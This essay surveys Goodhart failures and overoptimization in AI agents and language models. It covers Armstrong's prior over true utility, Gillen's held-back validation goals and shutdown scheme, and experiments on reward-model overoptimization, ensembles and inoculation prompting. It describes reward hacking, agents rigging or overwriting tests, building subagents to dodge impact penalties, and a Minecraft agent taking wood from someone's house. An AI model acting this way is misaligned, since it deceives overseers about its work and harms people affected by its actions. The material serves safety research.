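None of this helps with a variable that the designers haven't thought of. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could estimate the gap, and suspected that it would need deeper knowledge of the true utility. The commenter is right in the extreme case, because designers who knew W exactly could add it to V to get U and wouldn't need a prior. Armstrong's fact requires much less, only a comparison of two policies, but that is still information about U that V lacks, as Armstrong says in the comments.

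Neth describes a dilemma for anyone applying decision theory. A broad utility function, which responds to many features of the world, may capture what people value, but nobody can write it down. Designers can write down a narrow one, such as one that counts only money, but it leaves out too much and fails when an agent optimizes it. Neth compares this to a 1940s dispute about Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that the logic gives sensible results only after someone has chosen suitable basic predicates, and Carnap agreed that choosing them would need another theory.

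A mixture over 1,005 variables covers a lot and still reduces to a short formula, but it is broad only relative to the designers' list, so it doesn't seem to avoid the dilemma. Neth similarly argues that when an agent has to do well on a whole set of proxies at once, every proxy in the set can miss a feature that nobody can measure. He also thinks that having the agent learn people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because this seems no easier than constructing a good proxy.

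Designers could also keep changing the proxy. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy always consists of the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning the true utility gained per unit of resources. If the agent holds all other features constant and the compactness condition is met, it reaches the best attainable state. Neth objects that designers would have to measure sensitivity everywhere, which requires measuring true utility. But he accepts that revising a proxy can sometimes prevent it from failing.

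### Correction at every level

If designers stop trusting the proxy V and have the agent learn U from people, they must specify how it learns. According to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, they then plausibly have "the same problem one level up", because nobody knows how to specify a perfect loss function (the measure of error that a learning system tries to reduce) for the learning process either. If the agent also learns the learning method, the problem moves up another level.

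In *Pointing at Normativity*, a series he began publishing in November 2020, Demski responds by no longer looking for a level that designers can trust completely. He uses "normativity" for correctness in the sense of what one should do, and his main example is language. Children learn correct usage from people who make mistakes, yet some come to use the language better than their teachers. No known set of rules defines correct usage, nor does any collection of texts or any speaker's judgement, though all are good evidence of it.

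An agent that learned values like this would treat all feedback as possibly mistaken. It could also reinterpret old feedback and accept corrections to how it learns and to its conclusions. At the school, a parent might complain about a 7 a.m. lesson, which is feedback about one timetable. She might then explain that she was worried about sleep, not the subject, which corrects the agent's reading of her complaint. If she later adds that parents often keep quiet because they haven't noticed a change, the agent should reconsider a year of silence that it had taken for approval.

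People can't give separate feedback on an unlimited number of levels, so a lesson learned at one level has to carry over to others. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't ensure this. Suppose an agent has ten equally probable candidates, four of which share a flaw, and its designers rule out one of the four. The other nine, including the three with the flaw, each rise from 10% to 11.1%. Updating on Armstrong's fact works better because an inequality excludes every gap on the wrong side at once, but this works only for objections that designers can express as a comparison of results.

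Designers may object to how the agent reasons, for example because it treats people's values as whatever their feedback indicates, which makes manipulating people look legitimate. Demski argues that Armstrong's claim holds for such faults only if there is a method for giving a Bayesian agent feedback about its reasoning, and that no such method is known.

His own first attempt builds on the quantilizer. Other quantilizers choose its scoring function, base distribution and fraction q, further quantilizers choose theirs, and so on until another round would change nothing. He points out two faults. The system converts each piece of feedback into an update by a fixed method, so it can't reinterpret that feedback as it learns more. A harmful initial component could also choose harmless-looking successors that carry its errors, then disappear before anyone could give feedback on it.

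The AI Safety Camp team's doubt about extra levels is weaker against this idea, since Demski's levels let people add information that the agent lacked. It is less clear whether people could supply good information at those levels. They often miss considerations in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case, so their feedback about a learning method may be worse than their feedback about a timetable. Correcting every level may also be unnecessary, if an agent with a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful would do well enough.

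## How could an agent satisfy a rule against overoptimization and still overoptimize?

Even if the designers' rule against overoptimization is true and the agent obeys it to the letter, the agent may still overoptimize. A strong optimizer compares many actions and takes the highest-scoring one the rule allows. If the rule's wording allows something the designers meant to forbid, the agent is likely to choose it, because the rule has already removed the obvious ways to get an extreme score. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule. The grid robot that avoided the baby but crushed the vases was only looking for the quickest route.

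### Patching a goal of happiness

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates Yudkowsky's idea with an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power, and it then starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty, but the pattern repeats as the system grows more capable.

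| The system's plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people cocaine, marijuana or other prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
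| Pay humans to give people heroin | Humans or AIs giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the sixth patch, the system goes back to helping landladies and seems to work well. Its intelligence keeps growing until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and take care of the twitching bodies afterwards.

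In each round, the system has a proxy V₁, and the best policy it can find is some bad policy X₁. The programmers add a penalty P₁, so the new proxy is V₂ = V₁ + P₁, and the best option under V₂ that the system can currently think of is acceptable. Once the system can think of more options, the best one under V₂ is a policy similar to X₁ that barely avoids P₁. Good behavior after a patch therefore shows only that the patch covers the options the system has found so far. Arbital describes this as a major reason to worry about developers who have an incentive to fix whatever is visibly wrong today.

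The problem arises when an agent searches a large and complicated set of options without a full specification of what people value. It doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a designer who dislikes the center square can check all nine squares and be sure that no other square is almost the center. Chess is far too large to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play. Arbital compares the word "poisonous", which is simple for people to use, with the set of poisonous molecules, which is very hard to describe chemically. Likewise, "Make people happy, but not in a low-value way" is a short instruction only for a listener who already knows what has low value. Similarly, when lawmakers ban a profitable scheme, businesses may turn to a close variant that is technically legal.

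In the discussion under the entry, a commenter named Paul agreed with most of this but took the problem as an argument against building agents that maximize any explicitly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes X with an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions, because the approach looks "totally doomed". The person who replied guessed that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Armstrong's proposal is better than an ad hoc penalty, because its correction comes from evidence about values. But the agent still maximizes an explicitly defined function, V + W′, over every policy available to it, so Paul's criticism still applies.

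### The policy that Armstrong's condition doesn't mention

The condition in *All I know is Goodhart* compares the default policy with the maximizing policy. In the example with three policies, once the agent accepted that the maximizing policy was worse than the default, only the harmful gap remained possible, and the agent chose the moderate policy. Now suppose there is a fourth policy that scores 9.9 on V, and its gap is −15, 0 or +15 with equal probability, independent of the gaps at the other policies.

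| Policy | V | Average gap, given the designers' fact | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Near-maximal | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Maximizing | 10 | −15 | −5 |

The fact carries no information about the near-maximal policy, so the agent expects 9.9 from it and chooses it. One time in three, that policy's gap is −15 and people get −5.1, even though the agent has fully satisfied the condition. That is slightly worse than they would have got from the policy the designers warned about.

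The first reply to Armstrong's post predicted this escape for unrelated gaps. Gaps that are related closely enough prevent it. Suppose that, with probability r, the near-maximal policy has the same gap as the maximizing policy, and that otherwise its gap still averages zero. Its expected true utility is then 9.9 − 15r, so the agent goes back to the moderate policy if r is above about 0.33.

In the nail factory, r should be high for a policy that seizes 99% of the world's metal instead of all of it, since both policies do harm in the same way. But if some other policy scores 9 and has only a 20% chance of sharing the gap, its expected utility is 6, which beats the moderate policy's 5. For example, the agent might cut the factory's metal into smaller and smaller straight slivers, which raises the count of pieces without seizing the world's metal but produces no nails. The condition steers the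 agent toward high-scoring policies that fail in ways the designers haven't warned it about.

The designers could add the near-maximal policy to their fact. Its gap could then only be −15, so the agent would avoid it. The agent would next consider a policy that scores 9.8 and has an unrelated gap, and the designers would have to add that policy too.

The commenter's remedy is to extend the fact to every policy that scores too high on V, which would end the patching. If the line for "too high" is at 6, the agent goes back to the moderate policy, but if it is at 9.9, the agent still takes the near-maximal one. The agent isn't quite the satisficer that the commenter suspected, because it doesn't accept just any good enough policy. If there is a policy at every score, and the gaps below the line average zero, it pushes V right up to the line.

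A rule against overoptimization can be true and still set the limit too high. In the earlier example with U = x + 2y, true utility peaked when x was 10 and fell back to its starting value when x reached 18. The statement "every state with x above 18 is worse than the present one" is therefore true, but an agent that obeys it and otherwise maximizes x stops at 18, where the whole gain has disappeared. To make the agent stop at 10, the designers would have to tell it that every state with x above 10 is worse than the present one, which is false for the states between 10 and 18.

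### Penalties on the agent's impact

Other researchers have tried to express caution as a limit on how much an agent changes the world. One approach penalizes changes in attainable utility, which is how well the agent could achieve each of several other goals if it tried. The agent loses points for actions that greatly change these abilities, which discourages it from gathering power. Armstrong has described a loophole in which the agent builds a subagent to do the work. The penalty covers only the original agent's abilities, which don't have to change.

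Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent could currently score 10 on a side goal such as collecting stamps. If it builds a powerful machine that obeys its orders, it could have the machine collect stamps and score 50, so its penalty is the difference, 40. If it instead builds the machine to pursue only the main goal and ignore all later orders, the agent could still score only 10, and the penalty is zero. If the machine's work happened to make stamps easier to get, the machine could obstruct the agent just enough to keep its possible score at 10.

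The happiness system did the same when it planned a separate machine to give people heroin. Designers could forbid subagents, but their definition would have to cover programs, machines, hired people and companies that the agent persuades to help. Attainable-utility penalties and Armstrong's condition in *All I know is Goodhart* are both attempts to turn caution into a formula, so the difficulty with the penalties gives some idea of what to expect from his condition when a strong optimizer looks for ways around it.

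### Holding back part of the goal

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025), Jeremy Gillen, who had earlier worked on agents that limit their optimization according to the error in their proxy, suggests a way to detect such exploits. He starts from overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data in some odd way that doesn't carry over to new cases. Developers detect this by testing the model on data they held back from training, and Gillen wants designers to hold back part of the goal in the same way.

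This works only if the designers' description of the goal contains more than they need. A dataset contains thousands of examples, but a typical goal is short, such as "a cup of hot coffee on the desk in five minutes", so designers have to describe what they want in several ways. Gillen's main example is an agent that must copy a strawberry exactly at the level of cells, but not molecules. Designers can describe the result by its appearance in photographs, its chemical composition in each 0.01 cubic millimeter, and the number, types and positions of its cells. They can also describe the plan, for instance by specifying how much energy it should use and ruling out tiny machines that copy themselves. They can describe the consequences too, such as how the two strawberries should compare under an electron microscope and how little the biomass within 100 kilometers should change over 50 days and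 over 5,000 days.

They then divide these descriptions into a target goal, which the agent optimizes, and a validation goal, which it doesn't. In the example, the validation goal contains the cell counts, the ban on self-copying machines and the list of effects on the outside world. If the plan that best meets the target goal also meets the validation goal, it has passed a test it wasn't optimized to pass. If it doesn't, the target goal needs more work.

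Gillen warns that designers who keep revising the target until a plan passes are in effect training on the held-back part. Suppose the validation goal catches five in six harmful plans, and each revision of a bad target produces another harmful plan. The chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is about 84%.

The held-back part can also omit the same things as the target, since the same people usually write both. If the school optimizes marks and holds back attendance and the numbers of friendships and teacher resignations, the held-back measures will catch many bad timetables. But they will miss a 5 a.m. start that leaves them unchanged, because nobody thought to describe sleep in either part.

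### A goal that depends on the test

A planner that knows about the test is a more serious problem, because it will treat the test as an obstacle to get past. Gillen therefore puts the test inside the agent's goal. If the target goal is g, the agent's actual goal is "if g is correctly specified, pursue g, otherwise shut down". People can have goals of this form too, and one of Gillen's examples is "if God exists I want to obey God else maximize my own happiness". Expected-utility theory allows such goals, provided that the fact they depend on counts as part of the outcome.

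The agent tests whether g is correctly specified by working out the plan it would make now if g were its only goal, then checking that plan against the validation goal. It must work out the plan as though it would carry it out without checking it, because otherwise the simulated planner would take the check into account and design a plan that passes. Gillen calls this a "load bearing assumption" and thinks it reasonable, because game-playing programs already predict opponents' moves without giving the simulated opponent any information about its situation.

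The agent must also treat the correctness of g as a settled fact, like a past event, that a fair test can reveal but can't change. Otherwise it has a reason to rig the test. Suppose, as an invented example, that it thinks a fair test would give the right answer and g has a 60% chance of being correct. It gets 10 points for pursuing a correct g, some points for shutting down if g is incorrect, and nothing otherwise. The first two columns of results show an agent that treats correctness as settled, and the last two show an agent that believes a pass makes g correct and a failure makes it incorrect.

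| What the agent does | Settled fact, shutdown worth 5 | Settled fact, shutdown worth 12 | Test decides, shutdown worth 5 | Test decides, shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a fair test | 8 | 10.8 | 8 | 10.8 |
| Rigs the test to pass | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Rigs the test to fail | 2 | 4.8 | 5 | 12 |

If the agent's model of the world treats the goal's correctness as settled independently of the test, the agent prefers a fair test whether shutdown has the higher or lower value, because rigging the test would leave it pursuing a bad goal or giving up a good one. If the model treats the test result as determining correctness, the agent rigs the test to get whichever result is worth more. Gillen accepts that designers may fail to make an advanced agent's model treat correctness as settled, which he says "could be very difficult". He therefore recommends giving shutdown the higher value,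 so that an agent able to cheat would cheat its way to shutting down. Such an agent is useless but probably harmless, as long as the designers have specified shutdown well. If they haven't, an agent that badly wanted to be off might make sure that nobody could turn it on again.

Even an honest pass covers only the plan that the agent would make now, and after passing, the agent pursues g alone. If it later becomes capable of finding a better plan for g, that plan may violate the validation goal, much as the happiness system found new options after each patch. Gillen has the agent run the test itself, hoping to extend the scheme to cases where a violation becomes apparent halfway through a plan.

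### Clever solutions and exploits

One commenter objected that people will want powerful AI systems to find unexpected solutions, and that no principle separates these from exploits. People call a surprising plan an exploit only when they dislike the result. A method that blocks exploits will therefore also block clever solutions, which makes the system less useful.

Gillen replied that the difference is whether the plan exploits a mismatch between the stated goal and the real one, and that information about the real goal can reveal whether it does. He said the method has no downside if the validation goal contains only things that people actually want. That is right in principle, but the method is then only as good as the designers' description of the real goal.

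The commenter then said that designers lose nothing by adding descriptions that, as far as they can tell, duplicate each other. Using some of them as triggers for shutdown is better still, provided that a shutdown makes the organization rethink the goal. But if designers add a description only because it matches how they expect a solution to look, they rule out solutions they didn't expect. Gillen agreed and conceded that his post may have contained too much of this. He defended the requirement that making coffee shouldn't create loud noises, since he wants quiet as well as expecting it. The coffee list also requires the agent to use the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee grounds in the cupboard, which is harder to defend. An agent that served fresh coffee from a flask it found in the kitchen would fail, although most people would be delighted.

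Another commenter suggested that ordinary language might supply the duplicate descriptions, since people learn a word's meaning from all the contexts in which it occurs. Gillen thought that current language models do lean toward normal behavior and avoid most exploits of this kind, but wasn't sure that genuinely creative systems would do the same. A further comment disputed the claim about current models, citing a Claude model that was asked to collect wood in Minecraft and took it from someone's house.

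### Does the agent need incomplete preferences?

Another commenter asked whether an agent could believe that it had no influence on the test without holding false or inconsistent beliefs. Gillen replied that all its beliefs would be true. It would know that it could tamper with the test but wouldn't want to, just as a patient wouldn't want to tamper with a medical test when she needs the result to know what to do next.

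The commenter then argued that the scheme may need incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as exactly equal in value. Suppose an agent with complete preferences values plan A at 5, a slightly better plan A+ at 6 and shutdown at 5. It has no reason to influence whether A passes, but it wants A+ to pass and may try to make that more likely. If shutdown is worth 6 instead, the agent has no reason to influence whether A+ passes, but it wants A to fail. No value for shutdown removes both incentives. The commenter preferred to train agents to have no preference between outcomes that differ in whether their plan passes.

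Gillen answered that this argument's description of outcomes omits whether g is correct. The table gives him some support. The agent in the first column of results would prefer g to be correct, since that is worth 10 instead of 5, but it still gets the most value from a fair test. The commenter's reasoning describes the agent in the last two columns. Gillen added that methods that avoid any preference about shutdown seem unnatural to him and create other problems. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can build an agent that regards correctness as settled, and neither showed how to do that.

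### Defences that don't depend on a boundary

Patches, wider conditions and validation goals all divide plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a strong search can find plans near the boundary. A rule works differently if the agent treats it as evidence of intent, as Armstrong proposed for instructions. The happiness system would then infer more from each patch than its literal content. Suppose it starts with odds of nine to one that the programmers object only to the drugs they name, rather than to artificially induced happiness in general. If each patch is three times as likely on the broader view, six patches shift the odds to 81 to 1 in its favor. The system would then have a reason to leave people's natural opiates alone too, but only if it had considered the broader view from the start.

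Randomization is hard to exploit because it doesn't sort plans into allowed and forbidden ones. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action becomes than under ordinary behavior. If people would take the near-maximal policy once in 10,000 decisions, an agent that picks at random from the top tenth takes it at most once in 1,000. The same limit applies to building a subagent, whether or not the agent's goal forbids it. However, the guarantee weakens over many decisions in a row.

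An agent that searches less finds fewer loopholes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a hole in the rule and scores higher than any legitimate plan. An agent that draws ten plans at random and takes the best has about a 1% chance of choosing such an exploit. If it draws 1,000, the chance is 63%, and if it draws 10,000, it is almost certain to choose one. Taking the best of ten makes any plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it is in a single random draw, which is the same limit as a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth. However, the agent will usually miss the best legitimate plan too.

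Arbital recommends having the agent choose only among strategies that people have actively approved, instead of searching everything outside a list of forbidden categories. An incomplete list of approved strategies is safer than an incomplete list of forbidden ones, because a missing entry excludes a good plan instead of letting in a bad one. The approved categories still need careful boundaries. For example, a school that approves "extra practice" would still have to decide whether it can start at 5 a.m.

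Another kind of limit is on how fast the agent moves away from familiar conditions. *Recursive Goodhart's Law* discusses one writer's advice to "chill out", meaning to use a strategy that copes better with a wrong model because it doesn't try to "jump to the end". The writer says they don't know how to state this formally. In the example where U = x + 2y, an agent that raises x one unit at a time, instead of going straight to x = 20, gives people a chance to notice at x = 11 that things have started to get worse. By then they have lost one of the eight points gained.

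## What happens when trained AI systems are given such knowledge?

No published experiment appears to test the whole proposal. A full test would give an AI system a prior over true utilities and the designers' knowledge that maximizing the proxy does harm, let it optimize hard, and then score the result by a true utility that the researchers know. The robots in the inverse reward design experiments had a distribution over rewards but needed a minimum rule to stay out of the lava. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons that resemble the designers' knowledge, but only to train a single corrected reward.

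Other experiments, mostly on language models, test parts of the idea by replacing one learned score with several, penalizing models for departing from their ordinary behavior, or describing overoptimization to models in words.

### How a learned score fails

Developers often train language models on a learned proxy. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is V, and the quality people care about is U.

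Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize such a score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as U. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train much smaller reward models. They then optimized against the smaller models in two ways: reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one.

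They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for the original language model and grows as the probabilities of its responses move away from their starting values. U rose at first and then fell, while V kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and U is the gain over the original model, the curves follow

best-of-n: U = d(α − βd),

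reinforcement learning: U = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence that gives the highest U. Under the other formula it takes about 7.4 times as much. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

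Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because U keeps rising with V in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of such noise. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise has some other shape or another kind of Goodhart failure is at work. They could also use the curves to predict where U would peak for reward models of different sizes, so designers would know when to stop optimizing. But they could fit those curves only because U was known in their simulation.

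The pattern also appears in other setups. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds it with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. So for learned rewards, designers have good evidence for the claim they would put into the prior.

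### Several reward models instead of one

An agent with one reward model has no uncertainty about V. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues introduced some uncertainty by training an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Each member is in effect a candidate for U. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, which is a mixture with equal weights; the minimum; and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement. The example below uses invented scores and a multiple of one half, the value that worked best in their tests.

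| Response | Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| All members are right | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All members overrate it | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Between the top two responses, an agent that uses the mean picks the overrated one, while the two agents that use cautious rules don't. The experiments showed a similar difference. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimization, but the mean did once the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

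Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models trained on real human preferences, with less encouraging results. They pretrained five models from scratch, then trained each five times on the preference data. All 25 reward models did about equally well on familiar examples, but two with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

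Ensembles were more useful when their reward models varied more. On a task of summarizing online posts, responses picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's responses 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. Ensembles reached 87.3% when their members shared pretraining and 90% when their members were pretrained separately. Taking the mean of the members' scores did about as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse. These results favor mixtures over the minimum rule, whereas the results with noisy labels favor caution.

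The problem of scale came up here too. A reward model that learns only from comparisons can add any constant to its scores for a given question without changing its predictions. Taking the minimum of five such models' scores is therefore meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to pull the scores toward zero.

### Errors that every member shares

In the last row of the table, no way of combining the scores helps, because the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such cases. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. Summaries optimized for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.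 The ensemble drifted in the same direction as its members in every case. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

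σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five judges with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is one half, five judges cut it only to 60%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. In one test with real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives long answers 3 points too many, the scores are exactly the same as if long answers really were 3 points better. Designers need outside information to tell these cases apart, such as the result of a program that checks the answer to a sum. This is a measurable form of the objection about missing candidates.

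In their largest comparison, a small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and scores from five judges determined which attempt was picked. Picking by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, picking by their minimum score gave 10.8%, and using the best single judge gave 7.5%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given about 37%. None of the five other rules was reliably better than the mean at finding correct answers. The language model rarely solved a problem, so these differences rest on few cases.

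Bayesian reward models represent uncertainty more directly than ensembles, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes as still the predominant approach. The paper sets out an alternative that places a normal prior on the parameters of one reward model and updates it with the data. This is usually feasible only for a small part of the model, such as its final layer. If that layer is linear, averaging the score over a normal distribution of its weights gives exactly the score that the average weights give. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore behaves as if it had a single reward model, because opposite errors cancel, as they did under Armstrong's symmetric prior.

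*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also argues for a distribution over rewards. It turns this distribution into one effective reward, either by Bayesian averaging or by guarding against the worst distribution close to the estimated one. A standard calculation for the worst-case version gives the logarithmic soft minimum. If the uncertainty is normal with mean μ and variance s², this equals μ − αs²/2, which is the same as the ensemble's penalty on disagreement. The amount of caution depends on α, which designers must choose, and on s², which comes from the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty into training and estimates it with ensembles or prompts. None of these methods includes Armstrong's fact that the policy with the highest score is worse than the default.

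### Staying close to the original model

The KL penalty is another kind of caution. During reinforcement learning, developers lower the reward when the language model gives a response a much higher probability than the original model did, so the original model serves as the default policy.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping early. At every penalty strength, U depended only on how far the language model had moved, so the penalty ended the movement sooner but did not raise U at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste and colleagues, however, found that combining a weak penalty with an ensemble helped.

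A KL penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because it limits only an average, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each response can become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives some strange response once in a million times and that V overrates it by 1,000 points. If training raises its frequency to 1%, the average score goes up by 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty subtracts less than 0.02 points. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth could make the response no more frequent than once in 100,000, which would add at most 0.01 points. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while the KL divergence stays small.

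How much this matters depends on whether reward models make errors that large, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's question about tails. If the errors are no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, Afrin and Shihab's result implies that picking the best of 32 responses overstates quality by at most about 2.6 points on average, and picking the best of a million by at most 5.3. These limits don't apply if the errors have long tails.

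### Documents about reward hacking

Designers can also put their knowledge into the text that a language model learns from. The risk is that a model that reads about AI systems exploiting their rewards, or "reward hacking", might learn to do the same. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested this with two sets of fictional documents about Claude, the company's language model. One set describes Claude as always exploiting its reward when it can, and the other describes it as never doing so. Both sets discuss reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains an example of it.

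The largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of responses before this training. The share rose to 9.1% after training on documents where Claude exploits its reward and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. For a separate model, Haiku, the share rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first kind of document and fell to 2.9% with the second. The effect therefore depended on how the documents described the model's own character, not on the mere mention of reward hacking, although smaller models didn't always follow this pattern.

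The favorable documents cut reward hacking by only about a quarter. In the largest model, they also increased explicit reasoning about how to get reward from 0.5% of responses to 2.2%, probably because some documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. The documents told the model that it never exploits its reward and that its training environments are completely secure, whereas Armstrong's proposal would tell it that its reward is flawed.

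Later, more realistic training weakened all these effects and removed most of the worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that check a program. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for both honest and hacked solutions, and every model then hacked more, whichever documents it had been trained on.

### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to training examples that contain a bad behavior, asking for that behavior. They remove the instruction when people use the model. A hacked solution then shows the model what to do when somebody requests a hack, so it is weaker evidence about what people want in general. This is close to Armstrong's idea of treating instructions as evidence, except that here the developers change the evidence.

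Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming answers that all cheated by returning the value a visible test expected. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the visible test, the model learned to cheat less and wrote correct programs more often than it did without the instruction. Two of the four instructions tested left it better at programming than before training. Keeping the training unchanged and warning the model against cheating at the time of use was less effective than any of the four.

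The wording of an instruction matters. In a test on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

However, the behavior doesn't disappear. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious assistant. The model behaved well by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought back harmful behavior, and an instruction mentioning secure code also did so to some degree.

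Africa and Holmes measured this on recent models in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The table gives the share of programming answers that contained hard-coded results. For the last two columns, they gave the models the inoculation instruction or slight variations on it.

| Model | Trained without the instruction, normal use | Trained with it, normal use | Trained with it, instruction given again | Original model, instruction given |
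|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The Gemma row shows only that the model follows instructions, since the original model already hard-coded its answers when asked. For Qwen and OLMo, training had made the instruction much more effective at producing hard-coding. The researchers then replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, and removed the token after training. The English instruction and its variations now produced hard-coding in 30% of Qwen's answers and 10% of OLMo's, but still in 74% of Gemma's. They conclude that their method hides the behavior rather than deleting it. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6.

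Inoculation teaches models when to exploit a score and when not to, and the models in these experiments followed this well. But it doesn't teach them to doubt the score in a new situation that their developers failed to label, which an agent of Armstrong's kind would need to do.

### Stating the principle and following it

In Armstrong's proposal, the agent uses its beliefs about U to calculate which action to take, so changing those beliefs changes its choice. This connection is not guaranteed in a language model. Training may change what the model writes about reward hacking without changing what it does when it can exploit a reward.

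Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a gap of this sort. Earlier work had found that a model that learns to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious people, and that an inoculation prompt prevents this. They asked whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged its own hacked solutions more favorably.

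Then they trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass them by cheating. It became more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Using an inoculation prompt during the same training kept the score of the model without documents close to that of models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention that another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

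Documents did change later behavior when they created a new association. After reading that reward hackers favor judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link but, at this scale, can't override one that the model learned from far more text in its original training. Their experiment used one model and one environment, and its documents defended reward hacking, which probably contradicted what the model had learned before. Documents about the harm of overoptimization would agree with that earlier learning and might have a more predictable effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

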